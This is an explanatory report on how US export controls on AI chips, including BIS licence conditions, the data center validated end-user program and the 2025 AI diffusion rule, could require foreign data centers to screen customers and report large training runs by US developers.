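# Chip export license conditions and customer screening in foreign data centers

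## How US export controls reach chips in foreign data centers

The United States controls exports of the advanced chips used to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which also limits what it may demand. Many foreign data centers need BIS's permission to buy these chips, and BIS can attach conditions to that permission. So far it has mostly aimed these conditions at the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers, and at Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

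US developers, meaning AI companies headquartered in the United States, can rent computing power from companies headquartered elsewhere. BIS might also be able to use a condition on the chips' export license to require such a foreign operator to identify the US developers among its customers and report their large training runs, the computations that produce a model. That depends on whether the chips need a license at all, what the law allows BIS to ask for, what an operator can observe of its customers' work, and how anyone would enforce the duty in another country.

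### The rules follow the chip

US export controls apply to goods, so they can reach chips in foreign data centers even though US agencies have no general authority over foreign companies. A chip can be "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) wherever it is and whoever owns it. Anyone who then ships it, sells it or puts it to a new use may need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

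The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists what is subject to those regulations. They cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. They generally also cover foreign-made goods if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of their value, or more than 10 percent when the goods are going to a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive goods, any US content is enough.

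BIS regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. For example, if a Malaysian firm imports a thousand chips for its own research and later hands the machines over to the company next door, BIS counts that as a transfer because the chips have a new end user. In-country transfers are especially important for data centers because they let BIS regulate what happens to a chip years after delivery. BIS also treats software keys the same way as the controlled hardware they let a customer use. If BIS introduces a license requirement after the chips have arrived, new keys for them need a license too.

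American firms design many leading AI chips, but foundries in Taiwan make them, so a chip can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS asserts jurisdiction over such chips under the foreign direct product rule, which makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR because of the US technology used to produce it. The advanced computing version of the rule covers items in listed classes, chiefly entry 3A090 of the US control list for chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. The item must also be either the direct product of listed software or technology that is itself subject to the EAR, or made in a plant where at least one essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is the direct product of such US technology.

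In practice, it is very hard to make a leading chip that falls outside this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls it "extremely challenging" to exceed the agency's performance thresholds without US technology, software and tools. The rule also has a destination test, but it excludes almost nothing because the exporter only has to know that the item is going somewhere in the world. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it overhauled the chip rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

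A chip can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations and still ship without a license, because the license requirement depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licenses for advanced chips going to China. A year later it extended the requirement to three groups of countries, among them Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2026, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a license as well. A Norwegian or Japanese company that buys chips for a data center in its own country ordinarily does not. This seriously limits any reporting duty, because BIS cannot attach license conditions to a sale that needs no license.

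### What a seller has to know

Many of these rules apply only if a party has "knowledge" of a fact, such as that a chip will end up with a forbidden user. The EAR's definition of knowledge covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists or will come about, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. When a deal shows a red flag, BIS's term for a warning sign, the seller must look into the end use, the end user and the destination. If its inquiries do not resolve the concern, BIS expects it to ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

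The knowledge standard has a gap, because a company that sees no warning signs and has no duty to look for them may honestly know nothing. A rule or license can fill this gap by requiring customer screening, which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and whether the company may serve it. The company then has to collect these facts rather than rely on coming across them.

ECRA also authorizes BIS to investigate outside the United States, demand information, check buyers before granting a license and conduct inspections after the goods arrive. But BIS commits its officials to act consistently with the host country's laws "to the extent possible", and a company that obeys the EAR still has to obey local law. If a license required an operator to hand over customer records and local privacy law forbade it, the operator could not comply with both.

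### Where conditions attach

BIS gives permission in three forms: licenses, license exceptions and validated end-user authorizations. The conditions sit in a different place in each.

BIS issues licenses in response to individual applications, which describe the chips, the buyer and the intended use. It can write conditions into a license or publish criteria that applications must meet. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China includes the criterion that the recipient will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

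A license exception is a standing permission in the text of the EAR, and an exporter whose shipment meets its conditions may rely on it without applying for a license. One example is License Exception LPP, which covered modest amounts of computing power. It was part of the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 framework that BIS never enforced and has since removed. LPP could not be used for in-country transfers or for chips going to a recipient headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and it capped the computing power that any one recipient could receive each year.

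BIS vets a foreign recipient before granting it a validated end-user (VEU) authorization, which lets suppliers ship listed items to that recipient without individual licenses. The recipient must meet the authorization's conditions to keep its status. Under the January 2025 framework, approved data centers were to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

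A duty to report customers' training runs would have to bind the company that runs the data center for as long as the chips are in use. A VEU authorization suits this best because the operator itself holds it. An individual license could also work, but the applicant is often the seller, so the terms would have to bind the operator too. A license exception is the weakest fit because, although BIS could include a reporting duty in one, it would not have vetted the operator first.

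### Measuring chips: total processing performance

To decide which chips are too powerful to ship freely, BIS needs a number that works across designs. It uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The score includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Without it, a manufacturer could double or halve a chip's score by choosing which speed to quote. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains that the speed must also be the one "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that lets a chip skip zeros in a calculation. Nvidia doubles its advertised speeds to account for it, although the chip does no more arithmetic.

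Take Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip for training AI models. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, builds its speed up from the hardware. The chip has 528 tensor cores, the units that do the matrix arithmetic, and each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. That makes 540,672 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second the chip reaches about 989.4 trillion operations per second, and so:

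TPP = 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

Nvidia's own figures give the same result. The company lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the faster version of the H100, a figure that includes a doubling for sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the doubling, then multiplying by 16 bits, gives about 15,830. The product is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them twice as fast but each is half as long. The slower version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, comes to about 12,100.

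According to Tom's Hardware, the US government does not want chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more to reach China. The H100 scores more than three times that. Under the EAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, license applicants must state the total TPP of each item, summed over every chip in it. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

Such a total measures speed, whereas the size of a training run is an amount of work. A thousand H100s at full theoretical speed would perform about 8.5 × 10²² operations in a day, and real workloads fall short of that. Those operations could go to one large training run or to thousands of customers' chatbots, depending on how the operator uses the machines. BIS can therefore work out a data center's capacity from a license application, but not who will train what there.

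### Why renting out a chip was not an export

For most of the cloud industry's history, BIS did not regulate the rental of computing power itself. In October 2008, someone asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered with an advisory opinion that shaped the industry's position for the next seventeen years.

BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer, so the service is not subject to the EAR. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software or non-public instructions, that transfer is an export. When a foreign customer sends the results of a computation across a border, the provider is not the exporter. Because the service falls outside the EAR, the provider "is not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". However, BIS said that a US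 person still needs a license for a service that it knows will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. The customer sends data and receives processed data, but the software stays on the server, so no software is exported and there is no basis for requiring a license. In May 2026 the 2009 opinion was still on BIS's public list, along with one from 2011 on cloud computing and deemed exports.

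These opinions left a large gap in the controls once AI chips became the technology the United States most wanted to keep from China. A Chinese company needed a license to import an H100, but it could rent a thousand of them in a third country, over the internet, from an operator that had bought them lawfully. In October 2023, BIS acknowledged that China might get around the chip controls through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power for remote use, and said it was still weighing a response. *Throwing Away the Toaster* (National Law Review, 2025) cites this statement as a sign that the chip controls at the time did not cover such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, takes the same view of the law as it stood before November 2026.

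BIS now seems less willing to concede the point. In its November 2026 rule, it made assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments with Chinese remote users, and Morrison Foerster called those assertions "significant but contestable". The same rule narrows the old opinions by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS still does not treat renting out computing power as an export, but regulates the chips according to their intended use.

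The idea behind that move appears in the 2009 opinion. The inquirer had also asked about computers that a cloud provider received under License Exception APP, which barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them in person or remotely. BIS answered that the bar still applied even if the provider used the computers for a service that was not subject to the EAR. A license with similar conditions would have the same effect. A condition on the hardware can therefore govern a service that BIS does not otherwise regulate. Any duty to report training runs would rest on this principle.

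BIS then substantially narrowed the bar, holding that it did not apply in a pooled system, where a customer's job may run on any of many machines and nobody can tell which. BIS was concerned that the restriction would otherwise extend to computers that had never been subject to it. That concern is weaker in a data center where every AI chip arrived under the same license, though BIS did not consider such a case. The inquirer had also told BIS that providers cannot see which applications their customers run. BIS relied on the facts as presented and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. An operator that leases a whole cluster to one developer for months is in a very different position from a cloud provider in 2008, and might find it harder to claim that it does not know what its customer is running.

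### The American customer of a foreign cloud

The Commerce Department already proposed a rule on January 29, 2024 that would require US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to tell the department when someone uses their services to train a large AI model. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) summarizes the proposal.

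Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that each provider would have to set up a written Customer Identification Program to collect, verify and keep identifying information. A US provider would also have to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. Knowledge again includes awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from willful blindness.

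The proposal has not become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed in May 2026. There has been no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal since.

Even if the proposed rule were finalized in roughly this form, it would miss the case at issue, because it applies to foreigners who use American clouds. If a developer in San Francisco rented ten thousand H100s for three months from an American cloud company, the rule would cover the provider, but the customer would not be foreign, so the provider would have nobody to identify and nothing to report. If the developer rented them from a Norwegian company with its own data center, the rule would not cover the provider either. It would apply only if a Norwegian developer rented the chips from an American cloud company.

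The November 2026 rule does not close this gap either. It requires foreign data centers to identify their customers and those customers' owners, but the purpose is to find connections to China, Macau or another D:5 country. An operator can stop checking once it finds that a customer is an American company with American owners.

Duties placed directly on developers, such as those in state frontier AI laws, apply wherever a developer trains its models, but they rely on the developer to report its own activity. The data center operator, as a company that did not build the model, could give the US government a second account of that activity, but foreign operators currently have no general duty to do so.

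## The 2024 program for approved foreign data centers

BIS came close to creating such a duty on October 2, 2024, when it published a rule opening its validated end-user (VEU) program to data centers (Federal Register, 2024). The rule took effect the same day and required each approved operator to report to BIS twice a year on who its customers were and how they used its computing power. None of the questions was specifically about US developers or training runs, but BIS could have learned about both from a candid report.

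### What an approved data center gained

Until then the VEU program had served companies in China and India, mostly in the chip industry. BIS renamed that part "General VEU" and added "Data Center VEU." An approved data center could receive chips and other goods on BIS's control list if they were necessary for a data center and needed a license for its country. BIS excluded military items in the "600 series" and anything it controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

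The program's main benefit was predictability. An operator adding chips in stages from several suppliers would otherwise depend on a new license decision each time. Under the program, a supplier obtained the operator's certification about end use and compliance before its first shipment and could then keep shipping.

Each approval covered named sites in one country. The operator could move chips between its approved sites in that country but could not hand them to another company there, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. These limits kept the chips with the company that had made promises about them.

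The program was open to operators in any country where advanced chip exports required a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. In October 2024, the eligible countries were those in Country Groups D:1 and D:4 that were not also in D:5, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Operators in countries where no license was required, such as Norway and Japan, could not join.

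If BIS stopped requiring a license for an item, or the item became eligible for a license exception, the operator no longer had to meet the conditions attached to it. BIS could still review records of earlier shipments and pursue earlier violations. But if BIS had made reporting training runs a condition on the chips, that duty would have ended even if the operator still had thousands of them running.

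### How the review committee decided

An operator applied by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, and an exporter could apply on its behalf. The End-User Review Committee, chaired by the Department of Commerce, decided whether to approve the application. According to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the committee consists of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with other agencies joining as appropriate.

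The committee considered whether the operator had obeyed US export controls and used controlled goods only for appropriate purposes. It also considered whether the operator could protect its computing resources from misuse and diversion, what technology it planned to use, and whether US officials should inspect the site before approval. Other factors were the operator's "relationships with U.S. and foreign companies" and the host country's export controls. BIS also listed "end customers" as a factor, so the committee would presumably have used the customer list in its decision. BIS set no weights or passing score, which left the committee wide discretion.

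BIS was less clear about what the host government had to do. In the rule's preamble, it wrote that the operator's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to give assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. In its announcement two days earlier, BIS had written only that the program "may include" such assurances. The regulation itself does not require them. An operator without its government's support would probably still have been rejected, since the committee could turn it down. But the assurances concerned security, and BIS did not ask host governments to let operators share customer data with US officials, so local privacy law could still have blocked a report.

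If the committee approved an operator, BIS sent it a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions, which BIS promised to tailor to the risks. Examples of conditions included security measures, inspections, a ban on access for people working for entities or countries of concern, and a cap on the computing power the operator could supply to those entities or countries. BIS would then add the operator's name and sites to a public list in the EAR. That list has no column for conditions, so outsiders might not have known if BIS required unusually detailed customer reports from an operator. An operator that was not approved could still receive chips under ordinary licenses.

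BIS expected about ten applications. It estimated 29.4 minutes of paperwork per submission, a figure it took from its general filing system. That is hard to believe for an application that required a cybersecurity plan, a personnel plan and a description of the whole network.

### What the application asked

Every VEU candidate, whatever its business, gave BIS its names and addresses, its ownership, its subsidiaries and joint ventures, and an overview of its dealings with governments and militaries. It listed the items it wanted, their performance and intended uses, the address of each site that would use them, and any plans to reexport them, and it described its record-keeping system. Someone with authority to bind the company signed a promise to follow the program's rules and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

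Data centers had to answer ten more items. They had to justify their need for the controlled equipment, which would have given BIS a good idea of each site's size. They also had to repeat the overview of their government and military ties and describe any business with organizations on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, two BIS lists of parties that face special export restrictions. BIS mentioned Treasury and State Department sanctions lists in the preamble but left them out of the regulation's question. An applicant that followed the regulation exactly might therefore not have mentioned a customer that was only on a Treasury list.

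Several items dealt with security. Operators described each site's physical and digital protection, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and its rules for employee access. They submitted an information security plan covering cybersecurity, personnel, monitoring and incident handling. They also explained their network's design and named its service providers. BIS did not specify which background checks a personnel plan should include.

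The supply chain question was stricter than BIS's summary of it. BIS asked in the preamble for a plan to keep out "prohibited technology" and "prohibited vendors", but in the regulation it asked for a plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors. Read literally, that would cover power supplies and cooling equipment as well as servers, a very demanding standard for a new data center. The last item was an overview of the operator's compliance procedures and its export control training for staff.

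### What BIS would learn about customers

The application required "a list of current and potential customers of the data center". An operator could leave it out only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the law prohibited disclosure. The operator had to give only the customers' names, not where each was headquartered, who owned it, how much capacity it rented or what it wanted the capacity for. BIS would have recognized a famous American AI company, but it could easily have missed a newly formed subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

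BIS also did not define "customer". Suppose an operator rents its whole site to a cloud company, which rents the chips to a developer in San Francisco. The operator could list only the cloud company. "Potential" customers are even harder to define, and the list for a data center that did not exist yet might have contained little else.

However, the operator could not let the list go out of date. BIS treated everything in an application as a continuing representation, meaning that the operator continued to vouch for it, and required prompt notice of any material change. BIS did not say where the threshold for a material change lay between a new tenant that took half the site, which would surely count, and a start-up that rented eight chips, which surely would not.

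Other parts of the application touched on customers less directly:

- The technology control plan had to describe how much computing power the operator needed for each end use. BIS might have learned that an operator intended half its capacity for AI training, but not which customers would do the training.
- The logging and monitoring plan would have told BIS what the operator recorded about activity on its machines. BIS did not ask for the logs themselves.
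- Cloud providers had to explain how they set up their systems and managed tenants' identities and access. This would have shown BIS how a customer's staff logged in, which is a different matter from who owned the customer.
- The overview of business with restricted organizations would have revealed a customer on either of BIS's two lists. A US developer would not normally appear there.

The regulation contains no express duty to screen customers, but operators would have had to do it anyway to meet other conditions. They could not use the chips for any activity covered by part 744 of the EAR, which contains BIS's restrictions on end uses and end users. An approval letter might also bar people working for certain entities or countries, and an operator could enforce that only by checking who its customers were. BIS would probably have learned about the checks from the operator's compliance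 overview, but it did not ask for the result of each check. It would also have learned very little about American customers from this kind of screening.

### The twice-yearly customer report

Every six months, an approved data center had to send BIS an inventory of the eligible items it had received, with the dates and recipients. It also had to describe how it was using its computing power and provide "a list of current customers with a description of their utilization". This is the only place in the rule where BIS asked an operator to report what each named customer did with the chips.

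BIS did not define "utilization", so how much it learned would have depended on how operators interpreted the word. If a San Francisco developer rented 8,000 H100s in Riyadh from January through March to train a single model, the operator could have described that utilization as 8,000 chips used for 90 days to train an AI model, or as use of the site for "AI services".

From the detailed version, BIS could calculate an upper limit on the work done:

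8,000 chips × 989.4 trillion operations per second × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The true figure would be lower, and BIS could not tell from it whether the developer had done one large training run or fifty small ones. BIS could not calculate anything from the vague version.

The reports would also have come too late to inform a decision about whether a run should go ahead, though they would have served as a historical record. Reports for January through June were due on July 15, and reports for the rest of the year on January 15. BIS would have learned of the Riyadh run more than three months after it ended, and might not have learned of a run that finished in early January for over six months. The operator might even have left the developer out of the report because it was no longer a "current" customer in July. The better reading is that the developer belonged in the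 report, since each report had to cover the full six months, but BIS should have made that explicit.

Neither the application nor the report singled out US customers. The closest provision covers the committee's interest in an operator's relationships with US and foreign companies, and it treats the two alike. BIS did not ask about training runs either. The regulation sets no threshold for a run's total operations, and it does not require operators to say which model a customer is building or to report when a run starts.

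The regulation requires operators to include the listed information in their reports "as appropriate", and BIS planned to specify the contents of the reports in each authorization. It could therefore have asked for chip counts, rental dates and the size of large training runs, but the example conditions it published concerned only security, inspections or access by parties of concern.

### Records and inspections

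Operators and their suppliers had to let BIS review their records of activity under the program, on site if necessary, including the information behind the customer reports. An inspector in Riyadh could have asked for the records that supported the phrase "AI services". But the regulation did not require operators to log their customers' workloads in any particular detail, so the inspector might have found no record of how long the developer's job ran or how many chips it used.

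The chips would have been easier for BIS to check than the customers. Companies that reexported goods to an approved data center had to file their own reports every six months, listing the quantity, value and classification of what they sent. Suppliers also had to notify the data center in writing of each shipment or group of shipments. BIS could compare these records with the operator's inventory to look for missing chips. It had no similar second source of information about customers, because the rule placed no duties on them.

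### Whether anyone joined, and whether the program survives

It is unclear whether any data center ever joined the program. The list that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with the rule contains only entries from the older General program, as one would expect on the new program's first day. The later changes to the list that drew attention concerned China. In 2025 BIS issued a *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier reports that three Chinese facilities left the program at the end of that year. BIS has to publish the name and location of any approved data center, but it keeps information about license applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security approves its release. If it treats validated end-user applications the same way, operators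 may have applied and failed without the public knowing.

The program also lasted only about fifteen weeks in its original form. BIS was already developing further rules for it when applications opened in October 2024, and in January 2025 the AI diffusion rule divided it into national and universal versions. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* contains the guidelines for both.

The data center program has probably survived in some form, but its status since November 2026 is uncertain. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included the list of approved users, the application questions and the data center guidelines. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the regulatory changes that the AI diffusion rule had made, and in doing so amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the VEU program. The data center program is older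 than the diffusion rule, so removing only the 2025 changes would restore something close to the October 2024 text, although BIS could have used the same amendment to change the program further. Morrison Foerster describes the rescission as covering "most of" the diffusion rule and singles out several license exceptions and the control on AI model weights, but does not make clear what happened to the data center program.

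If the October 2024 text is in force again, the program could now cover more of the data centers that US developers might rent. Its list of eligible destinations expands automatically with the license requirement, so operators in Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries that BIS added in November 2026 could apply. Approved operators would have to send BIS the same twice-yearly list of customers and their utilization.

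## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, went much further than the data center program by requiring a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It took effect in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. BIS abandoned the rule days before that deadline, so companies never had to meet those requirements. The rule was still the closest BIS had come to screening training runs, because it set a size above which some cloud providers would have had to ask what a customer planned to do with its model.

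### A license for every destination

Before the rule, a company in Norway or Brazil could buy H100s without a license. BIS worried that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries like these. A worldwide license requirement would let it examine suspicious sales anywhere and give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. The requirement also removed the biggest obstacle to a reporting duty, because even a Norwegian buyer now needed permission, and BIS could attach conditions to it.

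The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their computing power per unit of area was high enough, so a manufacturer could not avoid the requirement just by making smaller chips.

BIS then divided the world into three groups. The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS judged that these governments guarded against diversion and that their companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers there could receive unlimited numbers of chips under a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). According to Morrison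 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), this left "effectively no export restrictions" on sales to the allied group. But the exception depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located, so a Brazilian company could not use it for its data center in Germany.

The rule was strictest toward Macau and Country Group D:5. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) lists the D:5 members, about two dozen countries including China, Russia, Cyprus and Zimbabwe. BIS would normally refuse a license for any of these destinations, or for a company headquartered in one, wherever that company operated.

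All other countries, including India, Israel, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and much of the European Union, were in a middle group. How a buyer in this group got its chips depended on how many it wanted.

License Exception LPP covered small orders, allowing each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts that at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. BIS counted the ultimate parent company as the recipient, so a company could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The recipient had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping.

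Larger orders needed an individual license, for which BIS set a quota of 790 million TPP per country in total from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 chips. BIS would presume approval up to the quota and deny applications beyond it. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its quota as much as doubled. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licenses generally lasted only a year, which made it harder for applicants to reserve quota they didn't mean to use.

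Malaysia's quota of 50,000 chips did not count small orders under the Low Processing Performance (LPP) license exception, chips that arrived before 2025, or chips belonging to validated end users (VEUs). The country could therefore have ended up with many times that number.

BIS wrote that this policy would let the middle group develop any AI model "short of the frontier". The arithmetic only partly supports that. BIS's controls on AI models began at 10²⁶ training operations, and a single H100 at full theoretical speed would take this long to perform them:

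10²⁶ ÷ (989.4 × 10¹² operations per second × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 1.17 million days

A company with 1,700 H100s would need almost two years at full speed to finish a large training run, and in practice much longer. But a country that put its whole quota of 50,000 into one data center could finish in 23 days at full speed, or in about two months at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. Chip quotas alone could not keep the largest training runs inside the allied group, so BIS also had to restrict what operators did with the chips.

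### Universal and national validated end users

For operators that wanted more than the quota allowed, BIS divided its data center program into two kinds of approval.

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies headquartered in the allied group, including the United States | Companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau |
| Where it applied | Any country except D:5 countries and Macau | One country per approval |
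| Computing power | At most 25% of the company's total outside the allied group, and 7% in any one country there; US companies had to keep at least half in the United States | Up to 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 |
| Expansion | 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data center | A new application for each country |
| Extra conditions | None when BIS granted the original application | Possible, depending on the location |
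| Customer list | Not required | Required with the application and every six months |

The percentages for universal VEUs applied to all the computing power the corporate group owned. An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s, for example, would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and could place no more than 250,000 outside the allied group and no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. The White House described the aim as "keeping frontier training at home" while letting trusted companies expand abroad.

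A Malaysian company with national validated end user (VEU) status could have installed about 40,000 H100s in Malaysia in early 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. To place 320,000 there under the 7 percent limit, an American company would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide. BIS set the national ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several national VEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling.

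BIS also settled which company should apply if one firm owned the chips and another ran them, a question it had left open in 2024. The owner had to apply, and a separate operator needed its own approval. An investment fund could not have bought the chips, obtained approval and handed them to an unvetted firm that dealt with all the customers. Requiring the operator's approval would have helped with a reporting duty, since the firm that knows the customers would itself have answered to BIS.

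The diffusion rule, however, required less information about customers than the 2024 program, under which every approved operator had to list its current customers twice a year and describe how each used the data center. The new rule kept the list only for national VEUs and dropped the description of use for all operators. BIS gave no reason for either change. For example, BIS would have received the name of a San Francisco developer that rented 8,000 H100s from a national VEU in Riyadh, but no description of how the developer used them. If the Riyadh site belonged to a Norwegian company with universal status, BIS would not have received the developer's name either.

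When BIS granted an original application for universal VEU status, it could not impose requirements beyond its published guidelines. For example, it could not require one company to report training runs as a condition of approval without changing the guidelines for everyone. BIS could impose additional requirements on national VEUs, depending on the risks of the location.

Both kinds of VEU had to be free of ties to the military and intelligence users that BIS restricts. They also had to disclose joint ventures with companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and to report investments from those places, except very small stakes in some publicly traded companies. BIS fixed two problems with the 2024 application. It now required VEUs to disclose joint ventures with anyone on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list, and it replaced a question about all Chinese equipment with one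 about advanced chips, advanced networking equipment, and products that the Federal Communications Commission treats as security risks.

A national VEU also had to explain how it could verify that its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping is a short message that a machine answers at once. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the ping must be within about 200 kilometers of the server. This method can catch smuggling, but it does not show what the chip is computing or for whom.

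Twice a year, every VEU had to account for its chips facility by facility, including any that had broken or that it had moved or sold. National VEUs also had to send customer lists, which had separate deadlines two or three weeks earlier.

BIS was inconsistent about the role of foreign governments. In the application rules it wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national VEU. But in the guidelines it made national VEUs eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and warned that they could lose their status if either side ended the arrangement. An operator in a country without such an arrangement could not have known whether it was worth applying.

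US officials did start preparing for applicants. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), a January 29 notice to exporters, introduced customs filing codes for shipments to each kind of VEU.

### The security standards due in January 2026

VEUs had to certify that they would meet three sets of security standards by January 15, 2026, eight months after most of the rule's other compliance dates. The standards covered the data center, its software and its staff.

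BIS required data center operators to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's security catalog at the "FedRAMP High" level, the strictest tier of the program that approves cloud services for US federal agencies. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year, and BIS could ask for the result. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to be able to detect tampering with the chips and have a plan for attempts to seize them.

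The software standards focused on model weights, the numbers set during a model's training, because anyone who copies them has the model. VEUs had to keep the weights of the most advanced closed models on machines that no other organization used. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the VEU could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

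That is a strict test. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte:

1 terabyte ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63 kilobytes per second

Almost any ordinary network connection is faster than that, so for practical purposes the narrow interface would have been compulsory.

The staff rules applied to anyone who could enter the data center without an escort. Operators had to exclude people who were on US sanctions lists or had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country. Someone who had worked for a private Chinese company could still get in after extra vetting. Operators also needed a program for spotting employees who might steal model weights or let others misuse the chips.

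One provision in the software standards, which bears directly on training runs, required operators to "generate logs and other records of usage". Operators also had to keep records connected with the guidelines for five years and show them to BIS on request. So BIS could have asked the Riyadh operator for its records of the San Francisco developer's work, and those records would have existed, which the 2024 program did not guarantee. But BIS did not say that the logs had to show how many chips a job used or how long it ran. The activities it named were fine-tuning and the use of outside companies' programming interfaces.

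### What allied buyers had to promise

An operator in the allied group did not need VEU status to fill a data center at home. It could use License Exception AIA, and in return it had to sign a certificate. The company that owned the chips signed once and gave the certificate to its supplier. It agreed that, without BIS's permission, it would not:

- send the chips to any end use or end user that BIS prohibits under part 744 of the EAR;
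- transfer them to an entity headquartered or located outside the allied group; or
- rent out access to them for training controlled models, meaning closed models that took 10²⁶ operations or more, for such an entity.

The promises about outsiders also covered companies in allied countries whose ultimate parent was headquartered elsewhere.

The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS before the first shipment if the buyer was receiving chips with a cumulative TPP of 253 million, equal to about 16,000 H100s. BIS did not explain this threshold. A cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 73 days at full speed, or in six months at 40 percent of full speed, so BIS may have wanted to know who owned the clusters that could train a controlled model in a reasonable time. The text is inconsistent about which certificates the supplier had to submit. Its opening paragraph requires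 all of them, while a later paragraph requires only those for buyers at the threshold.

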